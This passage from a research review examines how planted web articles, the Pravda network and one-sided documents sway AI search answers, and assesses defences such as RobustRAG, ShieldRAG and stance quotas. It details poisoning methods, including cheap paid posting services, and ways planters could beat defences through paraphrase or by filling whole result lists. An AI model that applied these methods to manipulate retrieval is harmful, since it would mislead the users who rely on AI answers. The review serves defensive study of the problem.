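These percentages overstate the articles' influence, because they cover only platforms that cited them at some point and start from the day of the first citation. Over the whole week and all three topics, 17.5% of answers cited an article and 7.5% used its content. But the result for the invented concept recurred in a test of ten more invented topics. Nine of them appeared in at least one platform's answers, and 28.8% of all answers used the planted content.

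Nobody else had written about the invented concept, so a search for it could find only the planted articles. The opinion topic had plenty of other coverage, and the planted articles' content seldom appeared in answers. The product had no earlier coverage either, but its content appeared almost as rarely, perhaps because questions about what to buy also bring up real products. Liu and colleagues caution that the topics differed in several ways, so they can't attribute the difference in results to existing coverage alone.

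The 3.5% figure is far below the 97% in PoisonedRAG. The two aren't directly comparable, since Zou and colleagues measured wrong answers to factual questions and Liu and colleagues measured traces of an article. Zou and colleagues could also add texts directly to the searchable collection. On the open web, a search engine first has to find a planted page, which then has to compete with other pages.

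Where the articles appeared made a large difference. In all five matched comparisons, articles showed up in answers sooner when they were on sites that the platforms already cited often. The best result for a rarely cited site came only after 20 posts, and 40 posts on a self-hosted blog were not cited at all within a week. The number of agreeing pages is therefore a poor guide to how much effort somebody put into planting them.

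In a longer run, Liu and colleagues deleted all the articles on day 11, but Doubao was still citing the invented concept on day 15. A platform may therefore keep using a planted page for days after the page is gone.

They also paid a commercial service $14 to promote an imaginary microscopy technique. Within 28 minutes of payment, the service had put up 13 posts on five sites, from accounts that had previously posted on unrelated subjects. An hour after that, Doubao cited one of the posts and repeated some of its invented details, which no platform had mentioned before. This was a single purchase on a topic with no competing pages, so it can't show how often such services succeed. But at that price, cost alone won't keep the targeting rate low for claims that could earn somebody more than a few dollars.

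### The dispute over the Pravda network

The best-known case of suspected planting is the Pravda network, a group of about 150 websites that republish claims from Russian state media and other pro-Kremlin sources in dozens of languages. It published about 3.6 million articles in 2024 but has very few human readers. One of its English-language sites averages 955 visitors a month.

In *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global 'News' Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools*, Sadeghi and Blachez (2025) reported that ten leading chatbots repeated the network's false claims about a third of the time. They work for NewsGuard, which rates the reliability of news sites, and concluded that the network was deliberately feeding false claims to chatbots, a practice others call "LLM grooming". In *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, published in the Harvard Kennedy School *Misinformation Review*,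 Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) put the figure at 5%. They blamed "data voids", topics on which reliable sources have published little, so that a search finds mainly unreliable ones.

Much of the gap between the two figures comes from how each team chose and worded its questions.

| | NewsGuard | Alyukov and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Claims | 15 false claims that the network had spread | 5 claims from NewsGuard's report, 3 well-known claims that the press had debunked, 5 very specific claims from the network's own stories |
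| Wording | One neutral, one leading and one malign version of each | Neutral yes-or-no questions |
| Chatbots | 10 | 4 |
| Answers | 450 | 416 |
| What counted as repeating a claim | Stating it as fact, or with no more than a caution | Confirming it |
| Answers that repeated a claim | 33.6% | 5% |
| Answers that linked to the network | 12% | 8% |

Two-thirds of NewsGuard's test consisted of leading questions, which assumed the false claim was true, and malign prompts, which were written to elicit misinformation. The 151 answers that repeated a claim could, in principle, all have come from these prompts, so the overall figure doesn't show what happens when someone asks in good faith. One published example is "Why did Zelensky ban Truth Social?" Ukraine's president had not banned Donald Trump's social network, which had never been available in Ukraine, but six of the ten chatbots explained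 why he had. Alyukov and colleagues instead asked whether he had banned it. Their appendix, *References to Pravda domains by prompt type* (2025), records no links to Pravda domains in the answers.

Timing may also have helped the chatbots in the second study. Alyukov and colleagues ran their test on April 22, 2025, nearly seven weeks after NewsGuard published its findings. By then, a search for these claims could turn up NewsGuard's debunking.

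The two studies are much closer on how often chatbots linked to the network. Leaving out the three well-known claims raises the second study's share from 8% to 11%, compared with NewsGuard's 12%. The results therefore seem to differ less in what the chatbots found than in how they used it, which is also what leading questions and the strictness of scoring would affect most. Neither team drew its questions from those people actually ask, so neither figure estimates how often an ordinary user would see these claims. The chatbots tested, such as GPT-4o and Grok-2, are also well out of date.

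Alyukov and colleagues argue that data voids explain why the models linked to the network. None of the 96 answers about well-known claims contained such a link. All 34 links came from the other ten questions, mostly in answers from Microsoft's Copilot. They reason that if the network had succeeded in grooming the models, links should have appeared across all types of question.

That argument would work against the theory that the network had changed what models learn in training. It is weaker against the theory that pages were planted to be retrieved, because such pages also do best where they have little competition. The invented concept in the ten-platform study was an artificial data void that somebody had deliberately filled. *Talking points*, Maristany de las Casas's (2025) investigation for the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, describes grooming as an attempt to exploit data voids.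 A data void and deliberate planting can therefore both explain the same answer.

Alyukov and colleagues accept that a campaign could target particular gaps but doubt that this network does. It copies pro-Kremlin material wholesale, whether or not Western media have covered the subject, and they would expect a campaign aimed at gaps to concentrate on obscure topics. This is reasonable evidence about motive, but a network that publishes 3.6 million articles a year will fill many gaps without aiming at them.

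The publisher's motive matters less when weighing the passages than it does in the public argument. The likelihood ratio depends on how often such passages would appear if the claim were false, whatever the publisher hoped to achieve. If five of the network's sites carry the same story, they count as one source because they copied it from the same place. Motive becomes important when predicting what will happen next, because people trying to influence chatbots will change their methods once those stop working.

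The chatbots did not always reject the network's claims when they linked to it. Of the 34 answers that linked to the network, four used it to support a false claim. Among the other 30, about two-thirds either warned that the claim was unverified or connected it with disinformation. The rest presented the network's stories as one side of "conflicting reports", which treats an invented story roughly like an honest report that disagrees with the others.

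### Google's rule against manipulating AI answers

Search companies can lower the effective targeting rate by removing planted pages before anyone retrieves them. Google now defines spam to include "attempting to manipulate generative AI responses in Google Search". PPC Land's *Google spam policies now officially cover AI Overviews and AI Mode* (2026) dates the clarification to May 15, 2026, and notes that it adds no new rules for websites but makes clear that the existing ones also cover AI answers. Pages that break the rules may rank lower or disappear from the results.

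Several of the older rules would apply to the kinds of planting described here. They prohibit mass-producing unoriginal pages to influence rankings, republishing other sites' material without adding anything, and posting spam on forums and blogs. But whether a page breaks these rules depends largely on its purpose, which is seldom clear from the page itself. Liu and colleagues point out that an AI answer shows the address of a cited page but not who paid for it, and that nobody should label a single page as paid promotion without outside evidence.

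According to the same policy, Google generally presumes that a new page is as good as the other pages on its site, and planters can exploit this. The presumption applies reliability weighting to a page that nobody has checked. It is a sensible starting point when the people who post on a site stay much the same, but it fails when somebody picks the site because of its standing. Google forbids placing outside material on a site mainly to borrow its ranking, but it exempts sites designed for user content, such as forums. Spam on those sites is still against the rules, but somebody has to recognise it.

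Even imperfect enforcement would help. If 1% of false claims were targeted and Google removed nine in ten sets of planted pages before they reached a reader, five agreeing passages would have a likelihood ratio of about 248 instead of 32. A claim with a 1% prior would then rise to 71% instead of 24%. Readers would need to know what share of planted pages Google catches to rely on the higher figure, and that number isn't in the policy.

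## Do people and language models allow for selection and motive?

Many people treat the evidence they see as if it were all the evidence, even when they know how it was selected. This error is called selection neglect. Enke (2020), in *What You See Is All There Is*, measured it with a task that participants could solve by simple arithmetic.

### Averaging what is on the screen

A computer drew six numbers, each equally likely to be 50, 70, 90, 110, 130 or 150, and participants had to estimate their average. They saw one of the numbers, chosen at random, and guessed whether the average was above or below 100. The computer then showed them every remaining number on the same side of 100 as their guess, adding numbers from the other side only if needed to reach a minimum of three. Like a retriever that tends to return passages agreeing with the query, it mostly showed people what matched their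 first guess. But participants knew the rule, and had to answer questions about the task correctly before they could start.

In one round the first number was 150, so the natural guess was "above". The computer then showed 110, 150 and 110. The two missing numbers had to be below 100, which makes them 70 on average, so the best estimate was

(150 + 110 + 150 + 110 + 70 + 70) / 6 = 110

Someone who forgot the missing numbers and averaged the four visible ones would say 130. The median answer was 120. A control group saw the same four numbers plus a 70 for each missing one, and its median answer was 110, the correct average. So people could do the arithmetic when all six numbers were on the screen.

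Enke scores each answer by where it falls between these two benchmarks:

answer = (1 − χ) × correct estimate + χ × average of the visible numbers

A χ of 0 is correct, a χ of 1 is full neglect, and an answer of 120 in this round has a χ of 0.5. Over eight rounds, people who had to infer the missing numbers had an average χ 0.4 to 0.6 higher than the control group. This average combines two different kinds of participant. Across three versions of the task, with 224 people in all, about 60% most often gave answers that were either correct or fully neglectful. Of the 150 people who were not approximately rational, 51 fitted full neglect exactly or almost exactly. Many of the others were inconsistent from one round to the next. Feedback on six earlier rounds didn't reduce the neglect.

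People might neglect the missing numbers because they never think of them, or because they do but can't work out how to correct for them. Enke ran further versions of the experiment to separate the two explanations, and most of the results support the first.

- When the computer showed four of eight numbers at random, there was no selection to correct for. Participants only had to count each missing number as 100, the overall average. If the visible numbers averaged 120, for example, the right answer was 110. Many people still gave the average of the visible numbers.
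- In another pair of versions, every missing number had to be 70 if the first guess was "above". The visible high numbers were all 130 in one version and awkward values such as 104 and 148 in the other. The awkward values raised χ by 0.2 to 0.3, although the correction was equally easy in both.
- A one-line hint to pay attention to the balls that the computer had not shown lowered the median χ from 0.5 to 0.1 and the mean from 0.5 to 0.3.

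Almost 80% of participants also gave the right answer when Enke asked directly for the average of numbers known to be on one side of 100. Since the hint didn't remove the neglect entirely, Enke concludes that some people have trouble with the logic as well. A search system designed to add up the weights of the passages it retrieved, and to give missing ones no weight, makes the same mistake as the full-neglect participants.

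### Knowing that there is a rule, and knowing the rule

*Some conditions (not) affecting selection neglect* (López-Pérez, Pintér and Sánchez-Mangas, 2022) varied how much people knew about the selection. Each participant had an urn of 100 red and blue balls, of which 10, 40 or 60 were red, with equal probability. In each of ten rounds, a computer drew five balls, putting each one back before drawing the next. It showed the participant every red ball it drew but, on average, only one in ten of the blue balls, and the participant then guessed how many of the 100 were red.

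A participant who knows this rule can easily work out that a ball that doesn't appear must be blue, and divide the number of red balls by the number of draws. The visible balls are very misleading to someone who doesn't know the rule. Over ten rounds, an urn with only 10 red balls will show about five red and four or five blue. A person who takes these for a random sample will think the urn is more likely to hold 60 red balls than 40 or 10, because more than half of the sample is red.

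| What participants knew | Share of guesses that the urn had 60 red balls |
|---|---|
| The exact rule | 31% |
| That the computer hid some of the five draws | 53% |
| Only that they would see up to five draws | 57% |

The right share was about a third. People who knew the exact rule showed little or no neglect, but knowing only that some draws were missing hardly reduced it. Confidence was about the same in all three groups and rose from round to round.

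This growing confidence is hard to defend, because the evidence of selection was growing too. Over ten rounds, participants would typically see about 30 red balls and two blue ones from an urn with 60 red balls. Only about one in 50,000 random samples of 32 from that urn would contain that many red balls. A reader usually can't detect selection from the reports alone, but these participants also knew that no urn had more than 60 red balls. López-Pérez and colleagues suggest that people without a precise rule to apply simplify by reasoning as if there were none. A background in statistics made no difference.

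Knowing the selection rule isn't always enough, since Enke's participants knew theirs exactly and many still neglected it. This is probably because the correction was harder than in the urn task, which required counting, while Enke's task required people to work out an average for numbers they couldn't see. Readers of search results are worse off than either group, because they don't know the rule that ranks their passages and it is complicated.

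### Silence and the best of fifty

Unravelling works only if readers assume the worst about anyone who stays silent. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) tested this with a simple laboratory game. Senders disclosed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information. Many receivers were not sceptical enough about what was withheld, at least without repeated feedback. Senders' expectations about receivers were accurate on average and closely related to how much the senders withheld.

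Unravelling can stop early if buyers are a little too trusting. In the earlier example of four equally common qualities, buyers should pay 1 for a product without a certificate. If they pay 2.2, sellers of qualities 1 and 2 both do better by staying silent. Their products are worth 1.5 on average, so buyers overpay by 0.7.

Selection is a bigger problem than silence when a source has plenty of evidence. In *The Selective Disclosure of Evidence*, Farina, Fréchette and colleagues (2026) gave senders up to 50 pieces of evidence and let them show at most one or at most three. The sender always wanted the receiver to guess high, but the receiver wanted to guess correctly. Both knew how many pieces the sender had, so the receivers' mistakes can't be due to not knowing the number.

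Receivers allowed for selection to some extent, trusting the same evidence less when the sender had more to choose from. But their guesses were too high in every version of the experiment. The errors were about as large when the sender selected evidence as when the sender withheld it, and smaller when the sender did neither. Selection caused more distortion overall because it was much more common. A sender with 50 pieces can nearly always find three good ones and has little reason to show fewer. A law that required senders to show three pieces would therefore change almost nothing.

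A minority of senders were more honest than the theory predicts. They showed their best evidence when the truth was favourable but held it back when it would have misled the receiver, so the messages were more informative than if every sender had been purely self-interested. People who plant documents are unlikely to hold back misleading evidence in this way.

The freedom to select material hurts the selector, as in *The Cherry-Picking Trap*, only if others discount that material heavily enough. *Persuasion Bias in Science* describes an experiment, based on a model by Di Tillio and colleagues, in which a researcher could manipulate the choice of sample to win an evaluator's approval. Researchers behaved as the theory predicted, but evaluators departed from it significantly. In theory, being able to manipulate the sample sometimes leaves the researcher worse off, but in the experiment the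 researcher always gained. Evaluators would produce this result if they discounted too little, though other mistakes might also produce it.

### How a motive enters the likelihood

Vigilance means adjusting belief in a claim for the intentions and incentives of its source. Oktar, Sumers and Griffiths (2025), in *Rational vigilance of intentions and incentives guides learning from advice*, derive the right adjustment from Bayes' rule. In their model, a speaker recommends an option and cares about the listener's action *a* according to

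*R*(*a*) = λ*R*_L(*a*) + (1 − λ)*R*_S(*a*)

*R*_L is what the listener gains from the action, *R*_S is what the speaker gains, and λ is the speaker's benevolence, from 0 for pure selfishness to 1 for pure altruism. The probability of the speaker making a recommendation *u* is proportional to

exp[β Σₐ *R*(*a*) π(*a* | *u*)]

where π(*a* | *u*) is the chance that a trusting listener would take action *a* after hearing *u*, and β measures how reliably the speaker chooses what serves these aims. A vigilant listener works backwards. How probable would this recommendation be if the option were good for me, and how probable if it were bad?

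Suppose a credit card is either better or worse than the alternative, and choosing the better one is worth 1 to the listener. The speaker receives a bonus worth *r* if the listener takes the card, and a trusting listener always follows advice. The likelihood ratio of a recommendation for the card is then

σ(β[λ + (1 − λ)*r*]) / σ(β[(1 − λ)*r* − λ])

where σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ). The table uses β = 4, with a benevolence of 0.3 for a stranger and 0.8 for a close friend. These numbers are only for illustration.

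| Speaker | Bonus | Chance of recommending a better card | Chance of recommending a worse card | Likelihood ratio | Belief, from even odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stranger | 0 | 77% | 23% | 3.3 | 77% |
| Stranger | 1 | 98% | 83% | 1.2 | 54% |
| Friend | 0 | 96% | 4% | 24.5 | 96% |
| Friend | 1 | 98% | 8% | 11.8 | 92% |

With a bonus at stake, the stranger would probably recommend the card whatever its quality, so the recommendation carries little information. The likelihood ratio of the friend's advice falls by half, but the advice still leaves the listener nearly certain.

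An incentive can also make advice more believable if the speaker and the listener gain together. Suppose cards that pay a bonus are better 75% of the time, and cards that pay none are better only 25% of the time. With the same likelihood ratios, a listener would then be 78% confident that a card recommended by a stranger is better if it pays a bonus, and 53% confident if it doesn't.

People's judgments followed this pattern in two experiments. In the first, 626 American adults rated recommendations for credit cards, houses and medicines. For credit cards, the recommendation came from a stranger, a neighbour, a close friend or a partner, who stood to gain between $0 and $1,000. The average ratings for the 16 combinations of source and incentive correlated with the model's predictions at 0.94 to 0.99. A cruder rule that subtracts the incentive from the trust explained individual ratings about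 as well.

The second experiment, with 555 people, distinguished the model from the cruder rule by having the listener share the speaker's reward, for example by receiving half of the bonus. Larger incentives raised belief, as the model predicts. The model's predictions had a correlation of 0.96 with the average ratings for all three kinds of recommendation, while the cruder rule's correlations were negative. But Oktar and colleagues had excluded 83 people who didn't understand that the rewards went together, and both experiments stated each incentive explicitly. The results therefore show that people reason sensibly about an incentive once they understand it, but not how often they notice one that nobody has pointed out.

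### Language models and paid recommendations

Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Are Large Language Models Sensitive to the Motives Behind Communication?*, first tested whether models distinguish advice from information that nobody meant to share. In a counting task with two players, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet changed their answers less after receiving the other player's advice than after secretly seeing that player's actual answer. They also changed their answers less when the players were competing, and people show both patterns. But when the models reasoned step by step before answering, in both cases they moved their answers much further towards the other player's than people do.

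Wu and colleagues then put the first set of vignettes to ten language models. Each language model rated the recommendations and, in separate conversations, how much it trusted each speaker and how attractive each incentive was. The researchers fed the trust and incentive ratings into the rational model and compared its predictions with the language model's ratings of the recommendations. The four large language models without built-in reasoning had correlations of 0.79 to 0.91. Two OpenAI reasoning models, o1 and o3-mini, had correlations of about 0.7, and DeepSeek-R1 had a correlation of 0.33. Correlations for the small models ranged from 0.29 to 0.61.

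This test measures consistency, so a model that judged trustworthiness strangely could still score well. The four large models probably didn't judge it strangely, because their ratings of the recommendations also correlated with people's at 0.92 or more. A model's role could greatly affect its score. DeepSeek-R1 scored 0.79 when choosing for itself but −0.14 when advising a user, which is the usual role of a system that answers questions from documents.

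The language models' agreement with the rational model almost disappeared on real advertising. Wu and colleagues took 300 sponsored segments from YouTube videos, removed the brand names, and asked three language models how good the product was, how much the channel gained from the deal and how much the channel cared about its viewers' welfare. They later repeated the questions with a reminder to consider the channel's motives, "specifically paying attention to their intentions and incentives". The correlations with the rational model, averaged over four ways of asking, were as follows.

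| Model | Vignettes | Sponsored videos | Sponsored videos with the reminder |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.91 | 0.04 | 0.21 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.85 | 0.11 | 0.23 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.88 | 0.05 | 0.10 |

The reminder produced a statistically significant improvement in eight of the twelve combinations of model and way of asking, but the highest correlation among these was only 0.31. Transcript length seems to be part of the problem. With the reminder, correlations were higher for the shortest quarter of the transcripts than for the longest in ten of twelve comparisons, and both were zero in the other two. A long sales pitch may keep a model from taking into account who is paying for it, much as awkward numbers distracted Enke's participants.

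A model's stated views on a channel's trustworthiness and incentives had little connection with its opinion of the product, but the low correlations don't show that the models believed the advertisements. Every segment was a paid promotion, so incentives probably varied less than in the vignettes, where they ranged from nothing to $1,000. A narrow range tends to lower a correlation. A model could also reasonably base its rating on what the speaker said about the product.

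Wan and colleagues reported a similar gap with web pages in 2024. They found that models of the time relied mainly on a page's relevance to the question when deciding whether to accept its claims, and gave little weight to signs of credibility. The models in both studies are well out of date, so neither result shows how current models behave.

### Good and bad advisers

Robinson, Oktar and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, tested models that had to act on advice in Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto goals but can't pull them, so one wrong push can make the puzzle impossible to solve. Five models each played ten puzzles, alone and with each of the five as adviser. The adviser had the solution and instructions either to help the player or to make the player fail. The players knew only that the advice might or might not be useful.

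The players solved an average of 72% of the puzzles on their own, 88% with helpful advisers and 37% with harmful ones. The 37% figure may be too high, because Claude Sonnet 4 sometimes gave good hints when it was told to mislead.

Skill at the puzzle did not reliably protect players from harmful advice. GPT-5 and Grok 4 Fast solved nearly everything alone. With harmful advisers, judging by their vigilance scores, GPT-5 still solved 88% and Grok 4 Fast only 24%. Robinson and colleagues then warned the players that the adviser might be trying to make them fail. With the warning, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro did about as well as they had alone. Grok 4 Fast improved but still did much worse than without an adviser, and the warning made little difference to DeepSeek-R1 or Claude Sonnet 4.

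Players that solved a puzzle despite harmful advice used more tokens in their reasoning than they had alone, while those that could solve it alone but failed with harmful advice generally used fewer. The players that failed seem to have accepted the adviser's plan and stopped working out their own, though the token counts can't prove that more reasoning would have led them to solve the puzzle. The vigilance scores depend only on whether the player solved the puzzle, so they can't distinguish a player that believed the adviser from one that had doubts and followed the advice anyway.

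### A motive is not a selection rule

A reader can recognise a source's motive and still misjudge its evidence. Fang, Hawkins and colleagues, in *A Computational Account of Epistemic Vigilance*, give the example of an investigator with drug company funding who truthfully reports that some patients improved but doesn't mention that most did not. An investigator who wanted to promote the drug would have said "most patients improved" if that were true, so the weaker statement is evidence that most did not. A reader who knows about the funding might miss this and just give the report less weight.

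The credit card example shows the same limit. However selfish the speaker is, the likelihood ratio of the recommendation never drops below 1. A selection rule can push a likelihood ratio far below 1, as it did for the speaker who named every head and could name only three out of ten. Selection can also occur without motive, as when a retriever is more likely to return passages that share the query's wording.

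Selected facts may do as much harm as lies, and checking each statement for accuracy would catch only the lies. *Falsehoods Offer No Persuasive Advantage over Selective Facts* (Allen, Tohidi and colleagues, 2025) compared the two in a randomised experiment and, as the title indicates, found falsehoods no more persuasive.

The experiments by Wu and colleagues and by Robinson and colleagues test how models respond to a speaker's motives. A direct test of selection neglect would have to give a model the same evidence under different selection rules, which neither set of experiments does. A simple version could use the ten coin flips. The prompt would state that flips 4, 6 and 9 came up heads, and that the speaker either chose those flips in advance or named every head. A model that allows for the selection rule should give a heads bias a probability of 89% in the first case and 6% in the second.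 In a harder version, the model would have to infer that some flips were missing. This is closer to ordinary retrieval, where a prompt may contain five passages without explaining how the retriever chose them.

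## Which defences still work when sources are coordinated or one-sided?

Every defence against planted or one-sided documents assumes something about the selection rule. *Retrieved But Not Reliable* (Tran, Dang and colleagues, 2026) surveys these defences and sorts them by the stage at which they act: retrieval, reranking, generation, or tracing the responsible passages afterwards. Defences at different stages can share the same assumption. Most rely on planted passages being either a minority of what the search returns or visibly different from the rest. A planter who knows this can try to plant enough passages that they are no longer a minority, and to make them resemble the rest.

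### One vote per passage

*Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) introduces RobustRAG, which stops planted passages from affecting how the model reads the others. The model answers the question once for each passage, seeing only that passage, and says "I don't know" if the passage doesn't help. For multiple-choice questions, the system takes a majority vote. For short free-form answers, it extracts keywords from each answer, discards those that too few answers contain, and has the model answer again from the keywords alone.

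Suppose a search returns ten passages, each passage that answers the question gets one vote, and three passages are planted with the same wrong answer. If the other seven all give the right answer, it wins by 7 to 3. With six planted passages, the wrong answer would win by 6 to 4. But the other passages often don't answer the exact question. If only two of the seven do, the three planted passages win by 3 to 2, and if none do, one planted passage is enough.

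The keyword version has the same weakness. If *n* passages give an answer, it keeps any keyword that appears in at least min(0.2*n*, 3) of the answers. With ten answers the threshold is two, so it drops a false name that appears in only one, but with five or fewer answers a single mention is enough to keep the name.

Xiang and colleagues can certify some answers, meaning they can prove that the answers would stay correct whatever the planted passages contained. For a majority vote, suppose a planter can insert *k*′ passages into the top *k*, leaving at least *k* − *k*′ honest ones. If the right answer leads among the honest passages by more than *k*′ votes, it still wins, because the planter can add at most *k*′ votes to the runner-up. With one planted passage in ten, the nine honest ones need a lead of two. With three planted, the remaining seven need a lead of four, such as 5 to 1.

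Using models that are now long out of date, Xiang and colleagues certified correct answers to about 70% of multiple-choice questions and between 26% and 38% of short-answer questions when one passage in ten was planted. A certified answer stays correct whatever the planted passage says. Accuracy under the attacks they tried was higher. One model answered 72% of short questions about the news correctly, although only 38% could be certified, and a cleverer attack might reduce the 72%. With five planted passages in ten, they could not certify any answers.

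One argument for voting is that a planter is unlikely to control most of the top results of a web search. That is plausible for popular questions but less so for obscure ones, given that a $14 service put up 13 posts in under half an hour. If planters can fill the whole list, voting doesn't raise the limit that the targeting rate sets on how much evidence agreement provides. Voting also doesn't correct the retriever's bias toward one side of a question.

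### The middle of eight passages

*PRA-RAG* (Tan, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) looks for agreement among the passages' vectors instead of their answers. By default, the method retrieves eight passages, forms all 56 groups of three, and joins the three vectors in each group into one long vector. For each group, it measures the distance to the nearest half of the other groups, then picks the group with the smallest distance. The chosen group is central, much like the median of a list of numbers. The answering model receives a weighted average of that group's vectors in place of the text.

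The guarantee requires more than half of the groups to be free of planted passages. With *K* passages, of which ε are planted, and groups of size *n*, the condition is

C(*K* − ε, *n*) > ½ · C(*K*, *n*)

where C counts the possible groups. One planted passage among eight leaves 35 clean groups out of 56, but two leave only 20. The guarantee therefore covers one planted passage in eight, whereas a simple vote survives three if all the honest passages give the right answer. Retrieving twenty passages raises the limit for groups of three only to three planted ones.

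Tan and colleagues also prove only a limit on how far planted passages can turn the chosen vector, which is weaker than proving that the answer is correct. On Natural Questions, this limit averaged about 70 degrees with Mistral 7B and 100 degrees with Vicuna 7B. Vectors at 90 degrees have a similarity of zero, so a limit of 100 degrees rules out very little. To conclude that the chosen group is clean, they must assume that most clean groups lie close together and that every group containing a planted passage lies outside that cluster. A paraphrase of an honest passage with one fact changed could break this assumption, and they accept that no method based on distances can then guarantee a clean choice.

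The method did better in tests than its guarantee suggests. With one passage in eight planted and Mistral 7B answering, it reduced how often the planter's answer appeared from 46% to 1%. The tests don't cover lists in which most passages are planted.

### Searching again

If planted passages fill most of the results, combining the results more carefully won't help. The consistency filters that Tran and colleagues describe, which discard passages that disagree with the rest, would then remove the genuine ones. *ShieldRAG* (Wei, Hu and colleagues, 2026) therefore adds a second search. The system first drops passages that share unusually few or many words with the query. It then gets a candidate answer from each remaining passage and rewrites the question once for each candidate. It retrieves five more passages for each new question and removes any it used in the first round. The model then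 extracts the well-supported statements and combines them with what it learned in training.

The tests planted up to five documents per question, in a mixture of three attack styles, and the first search returned five passages. The table shows the percentage of correct answers from Llama 3.1 8B with no planted documents and with five. TrustRAG is an earlier defence that looks for clusters of suspiciously similar passages and compares the rest with the model's memory.

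| Method | HotpotQA | Natural Questions | MS MARCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| No search, memory only | 56 | 81 | 82 |
| Search without a defence | 55 → 10 | 79 → 30 | 89 → 36 |
| RobustRAG | 43 → 12 | 56 → 29 | 76 → 35 |
| TrustRAG | 57 → 45 | 76 → 68 | 86 → 75 |
| ShieldRAG | 63 → 57 | 87 → 77 | 90 → 80 |

With five planted documents, RobustRAG did no better than no defence, as its theory predicts. It also lost accuracy when nothing was planted. HotpotQA questions need facts from more than one passage, so a model that reads one passage at a time often can't answer them.

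ShieldRAG with five planted documents was about as accurate as the same model answering from memory. This is useful because the system gains six to eight points from searching when the documents are clean and loses at most four when they aren't. But if the model never learned the answer in training, it can't fall back on memory when the search results are full of planted documents.

The protection from the second search also depends on the planter running out of documents. When Wei and colleagues let the second search return passages from the first round, it retrieved at least one planted document for 96% of the Natural Questions set instead of 58%, and the planter's answer appeared 19% of the time instead of 5%. The tests used at most five planted documents per question, and a planter with fifteen would have many left for the second round. Knowing the word filter helped planters only moderately.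 On HotpotQA, rewriting documents up to ten times per question to pass the filter raised the planter's success rate from 20% to 27%.

### Finding copies by their mistakes

Coordinated documents would do less damage if readers could tell that they had a common origin, because five copies could then be counted as one source. Dong, Berti-Equille and Srivastava (2009), in *Integrating Conflicting Data*, find copies by looking for shared mistakes. Careful independent sources will often give the same right answer, but they will seldom make the same mistake, because there are usually many ways to be wrong.

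Suppose each source is wrong 20% of the time, each question has ten equally likely wrong answers, and a copier copies 80% of its entries and works out the rest itself.

| What two sources give | Chance if they are independent | Chance if one copies the other | Ratio in favour of copying |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same right answer | 0.640 | 0.768 | 1.2 |
| The same wrong answer | 0.004 | 0.161 | 40 |
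| Different answers | 0.356 | 0.071 | 0.2 |

A shared right answer is little evidence of copying, but one shared mistake favours copying by 40 to 1, and two by 1,600 to 1. The method starts with a guess about which answers are right, because nobody knows this in advance. It uses the guess to estimate who copies whom, gives copied votes less weight, and revises the guess, repeating these steps until the results settle.

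This approach should suit networks that republish the same stories for years, as the Pravda network does. It is much less useful against pages written for a single question. The accounts that post them may have no common record to check for mistakes, and the reader doesn't yet know whether the one claim they share is a mistake. A yes-or-no claim also has only one wrong answer, which reduces the ratio for sharing it from 40 to about 4. Tracing known wrong answers to particular passages could gradually build up a record, although Tran and colleagues note that such tracing is still mostly a way to diagnose past failures.

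Similar wording is another clue, but coordinated authors can avoid it by paraphrasing. With Llama 3.1 8B, TrustRAG let the planter's answer through on 2% to 3% of the Natural Questions set when all the planted documents came from one attack method, and on 13% when five documents came from a mixture of methods. In *Factual Yet One-Sided*, Yang, Dong and colleagues (2026) found no near-duplicates among 588 planted documents written by language models. A comparison set of 1,478 human-written texts contained three near-duplicate pairs, one of which was two blank entries.

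Those 588 documents also share no obvious mistakes, because each argues for one side using true claims. Two people checked a sample of 252 and concluded that the sources supported every checkable claim.

### Two for, two against and one neutral

Yang and colleagues used these documents to test whether true but one-sided evidence changes a system's answers, and whether balancing the evidence can change them back. They chose 210 questions on 42 controversial topics, such as whether shops should sell birth control without a prescription. They planted two to seven documents per topic, all on the same side. At the highest level of planting, these averaged 18.9% of a topic's documents from ProCon, a collection of arguments for and against.

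The stance score is the average of labels that a language model gave each answer: supporting (+1), neutral (0) or opposing (−1). With nothing planted, answers by Claude Opus 4.8 scored +0.04. Planted supporting documents raised the score to +0.12 when they were 6.4% of the ProCon documents and to +0.37 when they were 18.9%. At +0.37, supporting answers outnumber opposing ones by 37 in every 100 answers. The planted documents restated facts from ProCon passages, so they probably added little new evidence and should hardly have changed a careful reader's view.

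The defence runs after the search and before the model answers. A small classifier labels the top 20 passages as for, against or neutral, and the system selects the two highest-ranked passages on each side and one neutral passage. If a group has too few passages, the system looks as far down as rank 50. The answering model's instructions also include a warning that the documents may be unbalanced and a direction to weigh the strongest evidence on each side. Yang and colleagues tested this with Claude and then with four models from other companies, at the 18.9% level.

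| Model | Planted in favour: before | After | Planted against: before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | +0.37 | +0.02 | −0.33 | +0.02 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | +0.37 | +0.06 | −0.42 | −0.03 |
| Gemma-4-31B | +0.32 | +0.05 | −0.10 | +0.02 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | +0.44 | +0.05 | −0.35 | −0.01 |
| Llama-4-Maverick | +0.50 | +0.06 | −0.31 | +0.04 |

Most of the improvement came from the quota. With documents planted in favour, Claude's score was +0.26 with only the instruction, +0.15 with only the quota and +0.02 with both. The quota works without identifying planted documents or removing most of them. With documents planted against, the average number of planted documents among the five passages fell only from 1.4 to 1.0. Maximal marginal relevance, which penalises passages that resemble earlier choices, let in slightly fewer, at 0.9, but the score was −0.15, compared with +0.04 for the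 quota alone. With documents planted in favour, the two methods did not differ clearly.

The four other models still leaned slightly when the planted documents were in favour, and in three of them the lean was statistically distinguishable from zero. Planting may have little to do with it, since Claude leaned about as far with nothing planted. A score of zero doesn't prove that individual answers are balanced, because half of them could argue entirely for a proposition and half entirely against.

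The classifier mislabelled about one planted document in ten, and these errors can stop the quota from working. For a question about electronic voting machines, two planted documents supported the machines by attacking online voting. Their hostile tone led the classifier to label them as opposing the machines, so they filled the two places reserved for opponents. As a result, four of the five passages were planted, compared with three without the defence. A planter could cause such errors deliberately, or fill the opposing places with weak arguments against their own position.

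### When the evidence is unequal

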